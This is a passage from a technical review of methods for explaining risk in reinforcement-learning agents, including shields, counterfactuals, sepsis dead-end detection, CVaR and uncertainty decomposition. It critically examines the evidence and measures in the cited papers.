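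Somebody has to write the world model, and the computed risks are only as accurate as its probabilities. If the model of the ledge leaves out frost, the explanation will too. Rieder and colleagues point out that any shield of this kind needs such a model anyway, so their explanations require no further information. This is true for engineers who already have a shield, but it doesn't help those who couldn't build one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, have since released a Python library that connects their shield-building tool to a standard interface for reinforcement learning, along with ready-made models of small grid worlds. This saves work for researchers who use those grids, but somebody would still have to write the model of a particular hillside.

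The assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards strengthens the case for blocking an action, since even perfect driving after the gate would leave the risk above the limit. But it can also make a permitted action look less risky than it is, because the shield only checks each new action against the limit and doesn't force the agent to take the safest one.

Suppose the limit is 7.5% and each of ten successive steps offers a shortcut with a 7% chance of an immediate fall, but a safe way out if the agent doesn't fall. The shield permits every shortcut. An agent that takes all ten has a 52% chance of falling, yet none of its actions would have been labelled unsafe in the explanation. This can't happen with a limit of zero, because a permitted action always leaves a way to continue without any risk. The highway and taxiway tests used a limit of zero, so the problem could arise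 only in Frozen Lake.

The execution tree shows how the agent would break the rule, but readers have to know the rule to judge how bad that is. In the highway tests, a violation means coming within 20 metres of another vehicle. A path that ends in "unsafe" may therefore end in a close approach without a crash, and the explanation doesn't show which. Rieder and colleagues leave it to future work to study whether people understand the explanations and to use generative AI to put them into words for non-specialists.

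### The agent's route against the user's

Most agents have no shield. People naturally ask why an agent follows its own plan rather than theirs, and *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) starts from that question. In its example, a grid with traps, a forest and a monster, a user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up.

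They turn the user's suggestion into a policy that the agent can simulate. If $Q_t(s, a)$ is the return the agent has learned to expect from action $a$ in state $s$, they add a bonus $Q_I$ to the actions the user proposed:

$$Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).$$

The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent follows the user's suggestion for a while and then gradually returns to its usual behaviour. This is a sensible choice for risk, and quite different from a shield's assumption of perfect behaviour. If an operator asks what would happen if a clumsy robot drove along the ledge, the simulated robot is just as clumsy there.

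A model of the environment, either given or learned alongside the agent, predicts the states that the agent's policy and the user's policy would each visit. Classifiers translate these states into phrases such as "next to a trap", and the designers mark each outcome as good or bad. The explanation lists the consequences of the agent's policy that the user's policy would not have.

A single simulated path conveys harm reasonably well, but it can leave out likelihood altogether. Van der Waa and colleagues build the path by following the most probable transition at each step. On the original ledge, 90 of 100 crossings pass without a slide, so the simulated robot never slides. An operator who asks why the robot isn't taking the ledge would learn that the ledge is quicker and see no drawback. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead build a chain of all possible transitions, which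 would include the falls but be much harder to put into a sentence.

An explanation that lists only the differences between two routes also omits the dangers they share, such as an icy bridge that both cross. It can help someone rank the routes, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough to use. There is also some evidence that contrastive explanations are no easier to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study on explanations of whole policies. Complete explanations were generally more effective than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. This may be because readers of a contrast also have to keep the other policy in mind.

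Van der Waa and colleagues measured only preferences and did not ask anyone to judge how risky a route was. They showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent. People favoured explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers acknowledge that the best single move was usually obvious in this grid, so explanations of one action may have seemed trivial.

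### What the agent expected

A simulation predicts what will happen. It doesn't show what the agent had learned to expect, and the two can differ. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record the agent's expectations while it learns. For each action in each state they keep a *belief map*, a table $H$ of how often the agent should expect to visit every state afterwards, with later visits usually counting for less. Whenever an experience changes the agent's estimate of the return, the same experience changes the map:

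$$H(s, a) \leftarrow H(s, a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s', a^{*}) - H(s, a)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the discount, $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the present visit, and $a^{*}$ is the action the agent rates highest in the next state $s'$. If the map and the estimated returns both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results always gives exactly the agent's estimated return.

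In the ledge example, this separates out the fall, which the average had hidden. A well-trained robot's map would show 0.95 expected arrivals at a reward of 10 and 0.05 expected falls at −50. These add up to 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, the same value as the park. An operator can see both the chance of a fall and the weight that the engineers gave it. But the map counts visits, so an entry equals a probability only if the event ends the trip and nothing is discounted, as with the expected number of unsafe steps. The map also doesn't show when events happen or in what order.

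The most useful test for explaining risk was in blackjack, where a player draws cards to get close to 21 and loses by going over ("bust"). Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained player with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21. But the weak player's map of expected outcomes for the rest of the hand showed a greater chance of going bust after drawing, so it stopped too early. Simulating its games gives different results from the map, and a developer who compares the two can see that the mistake is in what the player learned, not in the cards.

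In a pole-balancing task, simulation alone would have made the agent's predictions seem far more certain than they were. The simulator was deterministic, so repeated runs from the same start were identical. But the agent observed the state only in coarse steps, which spread its map over many possible futures.

Yau and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can recover such explanations after training. In their counterexample, two routes both earn 2, so the value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take. This shows that a value alone isn't enough. It doesn't rule out observing the finished agent or training a separate predictor for it, and later work trains such a predictor. The expectation that the agent formed from its particular experiences may still be impossible to recover.

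In a taxi game, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes in one case. In another, it showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place. All three tasks were small, and the exact consistency is lost with neural networks. The paper warns that a wrong map could lead people to make harmful corrections or hold the wrong party accountable after an accident. It reports no test with users.

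### When the trouble would come

An operator who knows that 5% of crossings end in a fall still has to know where to look. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, estimate the probability of each event at each future step. For a set of transitions $\mathcal{E}$ that count as the event, the estimate is

$$E_h^{\pi}(s, a) = P\left((s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \in \mathcal{E} \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right),$$

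the chance that the event happens $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its own policy $\pi$. They need no world model. A separate learner, trained after the policy is finished, estimates how often the event will occur within one step, two steps and so on. Each total builds on the next-shorter one, starting from the state that follows. Subtracting the nine-step total from the ten-step total leaves the chance of the event at the tenth step. The learner can use data from exploratory actions, which is how it covers actions the agent would not choose.

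Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method in a taxi game with limited fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, and running out carries a 100-point penalty. With 10 units, the predictions showed the taxi going straight to its passenger, with the pickup most likely at step 4 or 5. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first. A developer could read the taxi's refuelling threshold directly from the two charts. With 10 units, the taxi still had some chance of running out around step 10. The researchers suggest that engineers who would prefer the taxi to refuel could raise the penalty for failure.

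In a more alarming case, the policy sent the taxi south, with a pickup likely at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but also about a 0.5 chance of running out of fuel at step 6. That is roughly as expected if the trip took six moves and a single delay would strand the taxi, since 1 − 0.9⁶ is 47%. Going east to refuel first also carried substantial risk, and the extra driving made that option worse on average. The policy was near-optimal for the rewards it was given, even though it stranded the taxi about half the time from this state.

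Of the methods here that work without a shield, this one conveys likelihood best. The charts convey harm through the event's name and, if the designers wish, its reward. Because running out of fuel ends the trip, adding up its probabilities over the steps gives the chance that it will happen within the period covered. But the charts don't show which events go together. If a robot has some chance of sliding at step 3 and some chance of falling at step 5, the operator can't tell whether the slide causes the fall, a link that an execution tree can show.

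The predicted failure probabilities are accurate on average but can occasionally be far off. Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact calculations for the states met in 10,000 episodes and concluded that the explanations were reliable. The mean squared error for failure was under 0.00001, even for actions the taxi would not choose. But the chance of failure is close to zero at most steps, which makes a low average error easy to achieve. The largest error in a failure probability averaged 0.17 for the actions the taxi chose and 0.34 for the others. Contrastive questions are about those other actions, and an estimate that may occasionally be off by 34 percentage points can't establish whether a route meets a 2% limit.

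The errors were also mostly underestimates, which are the worse kind of error in a warning, because the learner starts every probability at zero. The charts show the missing probability as "terminated/unknown", which an operator could mistake for a trip that has safely ended. Ruggeri and colleagues propose adding confidence intervals in future work, which would partly address these problems. They argue that people find the probabilities of future events particularly easy to interpret, but did not test this.

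Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, instead modify the agent's own estimator so that it predicts the next several rewards one by one. This describes the agent's estimate more directly than a separately trained predictor can. But an expected reward is still an average, so −2.5 at some step could mean a 5% chance of a fall or a small delay that is certain. The method also estimates the agent's confidence in receiving each reward, and an explanation of risk would have to include that figure.

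### What a better run would have looked like

After an accident or a near miss, people ask what the agent should have done. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a run from the same starting state that earns more reward with the smallest changes to the actions. Their actions are amounts, such as insulin doses, so they measure the change as

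$$D = \sum_{i} \frac{|a_i - a_i'|}{|a_i| + \delta},$$

where $a_i$ is the original action at step $i$, $a_i'$ is the alternative, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They train a new policy to earn a high reward while keeping $D$ low, and obtain the alternative futures by running it in the simulator. Some states can be off limits for changes. For instance, a doctor's instruction to inject 0.03 units of insulin whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL can stay in force.

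In one hour of simulated diabetes treatment, the original doses earned a reward of 12.8. The best alternative earned 13.7, with a total change of 1.13 by the formula above. The reward penalises glucose that is too high or too low, so a higher score will often mean less danger. But the 0.9-point gain might mean that the patient avoided a dangerous low or that they spent a little longer in the ideal range. A clinician would need to see the glucose curve to tell which.

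The one-hour window is a more serious problem. Dong and colleagues note that insulin acts with a delay and that its effect persists. A larger dose might therefore improve the score within the hour but cause dangerously low glucose after the window ends. A counterfactual for a slow hazard needs to run long enough for the hazard to appear.

Their main measure counts how often at least one of a fixed number of simulated alternatives beat the original. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game, the method succeeded in 81% of cases when trained under one strength of gravity, but rerunning the ordinary trained policy from the same start succeeded in 61%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore needed no search for better actions. When the researchers required a fixed action at low sideways speeds, the method's rate fell to 31%. Dong's account for general readers, AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals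 in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), reports better alternatives in "over 50–80%" of test cases, which leaves out the 31% result. The test sets were also small, with 18 one-hour stretches of treatment and 12 landing segments, and no users took part.

This kind of explanation doesn't show how likely the better outcome was. Dong and colleagues first define the problem as finding the single best run a policy could produce, luck included. They then train on the average because the best case is too hard to optimise, but they still present individual runs. For a robot that fell from the ledge, the counterfactual could be "had it driven a little faster, it would have arrived". This would be true of one lucky simulation even if faster robots fall more often.

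*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) lists *certainty of outcome* among five requirements for a counterfactual, along with validity, reachability, recency and plausibility. Gajcin's method looks for altered states in which the agent would have acted differently, and favours those that a few actions can reach with little dependence on chance. Its explanations helped people understand an agent better than those of an earlier method did, but it struggled in a bike-sharing task with many possible actions. "Had the robot turned back at the gate, it would not have fallen" meets the certainty requirement, because turning back there works practically every time. The advice to drive faster would not meet it unless many simulated crossings supported the advice, not just the one that happened to succeed.

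## How can learned estimates of failure and loss be read as explanations?

A robot that turns back at the gate almost always avoids the fall, but once it reaches a dead end, nothing it does will prevent it. Doctors in intensive care would like to know when a patient is nearing such a point and which treatments lead there, but they have no reliable world model and can't try dangerous doses to build one. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, tried to learn both from old patient records. Their method estimates the risk of death, but the estimates are easy to misread.

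### Two values from the same records

Medical records rarely show which treatment is best, because nobody knows how patients would have fared on treatments they didn't get. The records are more likely to show that a treatment often ended badly, so Fatemi and colleagues look for treatments to avoid. They contrast dead ends, which nothing can get a patient out of, with *rescue states*, in which recovery is certain if the doctors choose the right treatment at every step. A wrong choice can take a patient out of a rescue state.

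They train two value functions. For the first, the reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. For the second, it is +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Later rewards count in full. Under the first scheme, the return is −1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who doesn't, so the average return is minus the probability of death. Maximising it means making death as unlikely as possible. If $Q_D^*$ is the highest average return that doctors can achieve after giving a particular treatment in a particular state, then

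$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D.$$

Here $P_D$ is the chance that the treatment leads straight into a dead end, and $F_D$ is the chance that it leads straight to death. $M_D$ is the chance that the patient avoids both for now but dies later despite the best possible care. The negated value is therefore the minimum probability of death after that treatment. The actual probability is higher if later care is not the best possible.

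In a dead end, this minimum is 1 for every treatment, no matter how far off death is. Davoodi and Komeili's sepsis score lacks this property because it fades the further back in time one goes from the deaths.

The second value is the maximum probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, it equals 1 minus the minimum probability of death, so one function would be enough if the values were exact. Fatemi and colleagues train both because learned values contain errors, and they raise a flag only when both indicate high risk.

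The first test of the method used a small grid with a zone that pushes the agent towards death whatever action the agent takes. The learned values separated most of this zone from the rest of the grid, even though training had stopped early.

They also derive a safety rule that the probability of doctors choosing a treatment should not exceed the best chance of survival it leaves. A treatment with at least an 80% risk of death could then make up at most 20% of choices. This safeguard is weak because it would allow that treatment up to one time in five even if a harmless one were available.

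### What a red flag means

The main test used records of 19,611 patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital, 1,881 of whom died. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. The records listed 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments for every four hours. Each treatment combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. Fatemi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

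A treatment gets a red flag if the first value is −0.25 or lower and the second is 0.75 or lower. At these thresholds, both values correspond to a minimum risk of death of 25% or more. A yellow flag starts at 15%. A patient's state gets a flag if the median values over all 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. Fatemi and colleagues use the median because the best of 25 uncertain estimates may well be an error. But a patient with one good treatment and 24 bad ones could then get a red flag without being in a dead end.

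The 25% is not a reliable death rate either. The researchers chose the thresholds to separate patients who died from those who survived, not to match the frequency of deaths. This kind of learning also tends to overrate options, which here makes death look less likely and recovery more likely. The second value doesn't guard against this bias, because both values err toward reassurance. However, each training batch of 64 examples included two extra final steps from patients who died, which could make death look more common than it was. The paper warns against treating red flags as exact dead ends.

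The table gives the share of treatments and states with a red flag at various times before the last entry in a patient's record.

| Hours before last entry | Treatments, patients who died | Treatments, survivors | States, patients who died | States, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
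| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The flags are clearly associated with death. At the overall death rate, about 96 of every 1,000 patients would die. A day before the end, roughly 12 of those 96 would have a red-flagged treatment, compared with 5 of the 904 survivors. So about 7 in 10 flagged patients would go on to die, but most of the patients who die would not be flagged.

The paper's best-known claim, that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduce their chances of survival, comes from the same row. "Terminally ill" here means that the patient later died, which nobody knew at the time. A treatment gets a flag if the risk after it is high, whether or not another treatment would have been better. If a patient faces a 30% risk on every treatment, all 25 get a flag, even though choosing one over another does no harm. The share of flagged states is nearly as high, at 10.6%,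 so many of the flagged treatments probably went to patients who were already in grave danger.

Showing that a treatment reduced a patient's chances requires comparing it with the alternatives. Fatemi and colleagues did this for 74 patients who died and 77 who survived, around the time of each patient's first flag. On average, the treatment given had a clearly worse estimated value than the fifth-best of the 25 treatments. This is better evidence for their claim, but it relies on estimates for treatments that doctors may rarely have given to such patients.

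The estimates also depend on how death and recovery are defined. Death is the last entry in the record of a patient who did not survive, which may come hours or days before biological death. It includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors tend to withdraw care when they see a certain sign, that sign will look like a dead end in the records even if further treatment could have worked. Recovery means leaving intensive care, so a patient who goes home and dies a month later counts as a success. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) suggests that considering what happens after discharge could be critical for learning safer treatment, even when the main goal is short-term.

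### Sicker patients get more treatment

The most serious objection to reading these values as explanations is *confounding*, which occurs when something else influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 100 severely ill patients get a high dose and 40 die. On a low dose, 50 would have died, so the high dose saved ten lives. Another 100 patients, all mildly ill, get the low dose and 5 die. A learner that can't tell the two groups apart will estimate the risk of death at 40% for the high dose and 5% for the low one, and will red-flag the high dose.

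In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found this kind of bias in policies learned from records. The policies were biased against aggressive treatment because treatment level and death rate were confounded. The paper proposes a correction and reports the confidence in each recommendation and whether the treatment was rare in the data.

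Fatemi and colleagues have 44 measurements with which to tell mild cases from severe ones. They also report that, before the first flag, patients who died and patients who survived had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard scale of organ failure. On this basis they reject the argument that the two groups were inherently different. That conclusion is too strong, because similar averages on recorded measurements don't rule out a difference that doctors could see at the bedside but did not record.

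The estimated values fell sharply four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doses of fluids and vasopressors rose steeply. This timing fits either interpretation. The treatment may have done harm, which is plausible because both fluids and vasopressors have adverse effects in sepsis, or doctors may have noticed that the patient was getting worse and responded. Fatemi and colleagues leave the question of cause to later work, along with tests at other hospitals and a review of the flagged treatments by clinicians. Until that work is done, a red flag can fairly be read to mean that patients in this condition who got this dose often died, but not that the dose endangers the patient.

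### Looking only at the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that estimates based on an average can be too optimistic. They keep the two reward schemes but learn the whole return distribution for each. They then compare the thresholds with CVaR, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Since CVaR can't be higher than the ordinary average, the new risk estimate can't be lower than the old one when both are exact:

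$$-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ \geq\ -Q_D \ \geq\ P_D + F_D.$$

A clinician can choose a smaller $\alpha$ to get earlier warnings, at the price of more false alarms.

The new number is no longer a probability of death. Under the first reward scheme, only two returns are possible, −1 and 0. If the probability of death is $p$, then

$$-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min(1,\ p/\alpha).$$

With $\alpha$ at 10%, a patient with a 5% risk of death gets a value of 0.5, and one with a 10% risk gets 1, the same as a patient in a dead end. A reader who mistook 0.5 for the probability of death would overstate the risk tenfold.

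So if the estimates were exact, the distribution would hold no information beyond $p$, and any advantage must come from how the networks learn from limited data. The newer method does seem to have an advantage. Killian and colleagues tested both methods on 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died, and theirs gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. This is weak evidence on its own, because the warnings also came earlier for survivors. A better test is how well each method separates patients who died from those who survived. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the older method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79.

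Most of that gain did not depend on the distribution. The new method also includes a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments rare in the data. Adding the penalty alone to the older method raised its score to 0.77, and using the distribution without the penalty gave about the same score. The abstract describes the overall improvement as "increasing detection by 20%". This appears to be the relative rise in the score from 0.66 to 0.79, so it doesn't mean the method detects 20% more of the dying patients.

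The patients came from the same Boston hospital, during a period that overlaps with the earlier one, so the study doesn't show that the method would work elsewhere. Confounding also remains. Killian and colleagues mention that clinical decisions may depend on a patient's lifestyle or insurance status, and they make no causal claims about the treatments.

### Two critics and a map

Doctors chose the treatments in these records, so the estimates don't describe the behaviour of any artificial agent. Shefin and colleagues' method, xSRL, estimates risk for one particular agent. It takes a finished policy and trains two critics on steps recorded while the agent follows it. The task critic estimates future reward. The risk critic estimates $Q_{\mathrm{risk}}(s,a)$, the expected discounted total of safety costs after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

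In this set-up, breaking a safety constraint ends the run, so if each violation counts as 1, the risk estimate is a discounted probability of a violation. The estimate assumes the agent behaves as usual from then on, whereas the hospital values assume the best possible care. For a robot already on the ledge, the risk is 5% if it behaves as usual (ignoring the discount) and 1% if it behaves as well as possible.

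Two estimates can show reward and risk separately, where a single value combines them. Suppose the engineers take the penalty for a fall out of the reward and record each fall as a safety cost of 1. The ledge then has a task estimate of 9.5 and a risk estimate of 0.05, compared with 7 and 0 for the park. An operator can now see that the ledge offers more reward and more danger than the park, whereas the old value was 7 for both.

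A developer also wants to know where on the route the danger lies, and a list of estimates for thousands of states would be unreadable. xSRL therefore attaches the numbers to a graph made by the same team's earlier method, CAPS. The user supplies simple descriptions, which for the robot might include "near the edge" or "on wet ground". CAPS groups similar states from up to 500 recorded steps, labels each group with these descriptions, and draws arrows for the agent's actions and their probabilities. It chooses a grouping that predicts the agent's movements reasonably well and is still easy to read. xSRL then averages each critic's estimates over the $n$ states in a group $B$:

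$$Q_{\mathrm{risk}}(B,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in B} Q_{\mathrm{risk}}(s,a).$$

A developer can follow the graph's arrows from the start and see where the risk begins to rise. But a group's average risk can hide a dangerous position. A group with nine positions at no risk and one at 50% has the same 5% average as a group with ten positions at 5% each. Printing the highest risk in each group next to the average would help. The graph also adds its own errors, which were sizeable in the team's fidelity tests.

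Some agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the risk critic's estimate passes a limit. For these agents, xSRL labels each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision". The label shows an operator whether the safety policy made the agent turn, which neither critic's estimate shows. It is based on which policy made most of the decisions in the group, so an arrow would still be labeled "task decision" if the safety policy had made 40% of them.

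### What a curve shows that an average hides

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, display the whole return distribution for each action as a curve, with three marks on it. The first is the value $Q$, the average return. The second is a measure of risk $R$, taken from the worst outcomes. The third is a *utility* $U$ between the two, which the agent uses to choose its action:

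$$U(s,a) = \alpha\,Q(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,R(s,a).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, not the share of outcomes in CVaR. At 1, only the average affects the agent's choices, and at 0, only the risk does.

For the delivery robot, the curve for the park route would have a single peak at 7. The curve for the ledge route would have a tall peak at 10 and a small one at −50. The value mark would be at 7 on both curves, but people could see from their shapes that only the ledge route can end in disaster.

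The curve can also correct a misleading risk mark. In their experiments, Théate and Ernst measure risk by *value at risk* over the worst 10%, which is the return at the boundary of that share. Out of 100 typical trips along the ledge, five end in a fall, so the tenth-worst is an ordinary delivery with a return of 10. CVaR averages all ten of the worst trips and so includes the falls. With equal weight on value and risk, as in their experiments, the two measures lead to opposite choices:

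| | Ledge | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 7 | 7 |
| Value at risk, worst 10% | 10 | 7 |
| Utility with value at risk | 8.5 | 7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −20 | 7 |
| Utility with CVaR | −6.5 | 7 |

A robot that used value at risk would take the ledge and rate it *less* risky than the park. All three of its marks would look reassuring, and the operator could see the danger only from the small peak at −50.

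Théate and Ernst tested their risk-sensitive agent on three grids of nine squares each, with random rewards, gusts of wind and a trap. On one grid, it averaged 0.333 and an ordinary agent averaged 0.347, so comparing only the averages would show almost no difference between them. But the value at risk was 0.018 for the risk-sensitive agent and −1.03 for the ordinary one.

The learned curves kept the separate peaks that had been built into the test grids. The researchers judged this by eye and did not test whether other people could read the display. A small peak is easy to overlook, and on the ledge it would represent only one-nineteenth as many trips as the large one. Engineers also have to set the range of returns in advance (−2 to 2 in these tests), and an outcome far below that range would not appear at its true value. A peak at −50 would have no label, so someone would still need to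 tell the operator that it represents a fall.

### Chance and ignorance at the bedside

A wide return distribution may mean that the outcome depends on luck or that the agent has too little data. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) separates these two causes for a system that recommends sepsis treatments. The method learns many plausible versions of the distribution instead of one. Differences between the versions indicate uncertainty from too little data, and the spread within the typical version indicates uncertainty from chance.

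If $y_i(\theta)$ is the return at the $i$-th step from worst to best in version $\theta$, the two measures are

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{knowledge}} = E_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i(\theta))\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\mathrm{chance}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[E_\theta(y_i(\theta))\big].$$

Suppose a robot has two routes, with two versions for each. Each version gives one return for the worse half of trips and one for the better half.

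| Route | Version A | Version B | Knowledge | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy bridge | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Unexplored meadow | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 25 | 0 |

Both routes have an average of 5 and a total variance of 25. All the versions predict that half the trips over the bridge go badly, while only some predict any bad trips through the meadow.

Festor and colleagues checked the measures on two small grids and got the results one would hope for. The first grid had no randomness. When they removed most of the data about its central square, the knowledge uncertainty there rose. In the second, wind pushed the agent towards a cliff 20% of the time. Chance uncertainty was highest where the agent still had a long way to walk along the edge. Knowledge uncertainty was higher in the far squares, which the agent seldom reached because it often fell first.

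The hospital version had 752 patient states and 25 treatments. Knowledge uncertainty was mostly low in common states and high only in rarer ones. The researchers sketch a screen that would show each recommendation with a confidence score, based on knowledge uncertainty, and an indication of how much the patient's outcome may vary, based on chance uncertainty. If chance uncertainty is high, doctors should watch the patient particularly closely. If knowledge uncertainty is high, they should give the recommendation little weight. Showing the two separately is more useful than a single warning because they call for different responses. The researchers did not report testing the screen with clinicians.

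They also suggest that doctors could concentrate on patients with high uncertainty and leave the others "under the care" of the system. That would be dangerous, because low uncertainty doesn't mean low risk. If a patient is certain to die and the records contain many similar cases, both measures will be close to zero. The screen would also have to show the expected outcome. A high confidence score doesn't protect against confounding either. With a million records like those in the dosing example, the system would report extremely high confidence that the high dose was the dangerous one.

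### When does a number explain anything?

*Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, an editorial, criticizes ordinary risk scores for identifying patients who may die without showing doctors how to reduce the danger. It presents reinforcement learning as the remedy because the method recommends a treatment. But a recommended dose doesn't explain the danger either. Similarly, an operator who sees "5%" learns how risky the ledge is but learns nothing about the gravel.

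A series of estimates can explain more than a single one because it shows when the danger arose and can separate a bad decision from bad luck. At the gate after rain, the smallest achievable risk of a fall is 0, since the robot can turn back. If it goes on, the risk is 3.9%. If it then slides straight onto the shelf, the risk is 50%. The decision therefore added 3.9 percentage points and the slide added 46.1. An accident investigator would know to look beyond the robot's choice, but would still have to find out why the ground gave way.

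Fatemi and colleagues plot this kind of series for individual patients. One patient's values dropped suddenly between two four-hour periods, shortly before the presumed start of sepsis, and never recovered. From the drop, a doctor can see which hours of the record to reread. The researchers also say that clinicians' notes, including talk of moving a patient to comfort care only, confirm that dead ends exist. The notes show that the doctors saw little hope, but they don't prove that no treatment could have worked.

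A number can explain a decision if the agent used it to decide. An agent like the one Théate and Ernst describe compares utilities, so if it goes through the park because 7 is more than −6.5, those utilities explain its choice. A critic trained afterwards did not influence the choice. Suppose a robot keeps taking the ledge and falling. It estimates the risk at 0.5%, while a critic trained on its logged trips estimates 5%. The robot's own estimate helps explain why it takes the ledge, whereas the critic's describes how often it falls. A developer who saw only the critic's figure might make the robot more cautious, thinking it was willing to accept a 5% risk, when the fault is that it underestimates the risk.

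xSRL can mix the two kinds of number. If the agent already has its own estimate of future reward, Shefin and colleagues use that in place of a new task critic, but they still train the risk critic separately. The graph may then show what the agent expected to gain next to a risk that it never calculated, so each number should carry a label with its origin.

The hospital values don't explain any of the decisions in the records, because the doctors who made those decisions never saw the values. But if a doctor now lowers a dose because of a red flag, the flag helps explain that decision, even if the dose did not contribute to the earlier deaths.

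## When does the choice of action matter most?

Someone supervising twenty delivery robots, each making a decision every second, can check only a few of those decisions and needs to know which ones to look at. Most methods for choosing them measure the *stakes*, meaning how much depends on the agent's next action. High stakes are easy to confuse with high risk, and one measure of the stakes is even called "riskiness".

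### Best action minus worst action

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how one program could teach another when it may give advice only a limited number of times. The teacher saved its advice for states where a wrong move would be costly. If $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected from action $a$ in state $s$, the importance of the state is

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

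Suppose a robot on a narrow stretch of the ledge expects a return of 10 from continuing, 7 from stopping and −50 from turning. The gap between the best and worst actions is 60. On a wide path in the park, where the three actions are worth 7, 6 and 5, the gap is 2. If all the actions are worth the same, the gap is 0, and Torrey and Taylor call the state unimportant.

Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called this gap "Riskiness". Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, included it in a toolkit that points operators to moments worth investigating. The toolkit separately measures uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of data, but none of its measures is a probability of failure.

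Some agents learn how probable each action should be, but not what it is worth. For these, Sequeira and Gervasio use the probabilities of the two most likely actions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and rescale the difference to run from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{Riskiness} = 2(p_1 - p_2) - 1.$$

An agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has a riskiness of 0.7. Sequeira and Gervasio expect riskiness to be close to their measure of the agent's confidence, but suggest that it may also reveal an action the agent should never take. The formula seems unsuited to revealing such an action. If the robot goes on half the time, stops half the time and never turns, its riskiness is −1, the lowest possible score, even though turning would send it over the edge.

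Researchers also disagree about what an agent's confidence shows. *CARL* (2025), which uses criticality to direct training, looks for critical states where the agent is undecided, because the best of several plausible actions is hard to identify there. Sequeira and Gervasio's formula would tend to give the same states low scores. Both may be right about different agents. A well-trained robot may be confident because it has learned that the alternatives are bad, while one that is still learning may be undecided in the states where it has the most to learn.

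Even when action values are available, the worst action may be the wrong one to compare with the best. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-best value from the best. With values of 10, −50 and −50, the difference is 60, so this measure identifies states with only one good action. With 10, 10 and −50, the difference is 0, and the measure misses the danger of the third action. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) similarly treats a large gap as less critical when several actions are good. This makes sense for judging how hard the decision is, but an operator may still want to know that one of the options is fatal.

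### Choosing clips for people to watch

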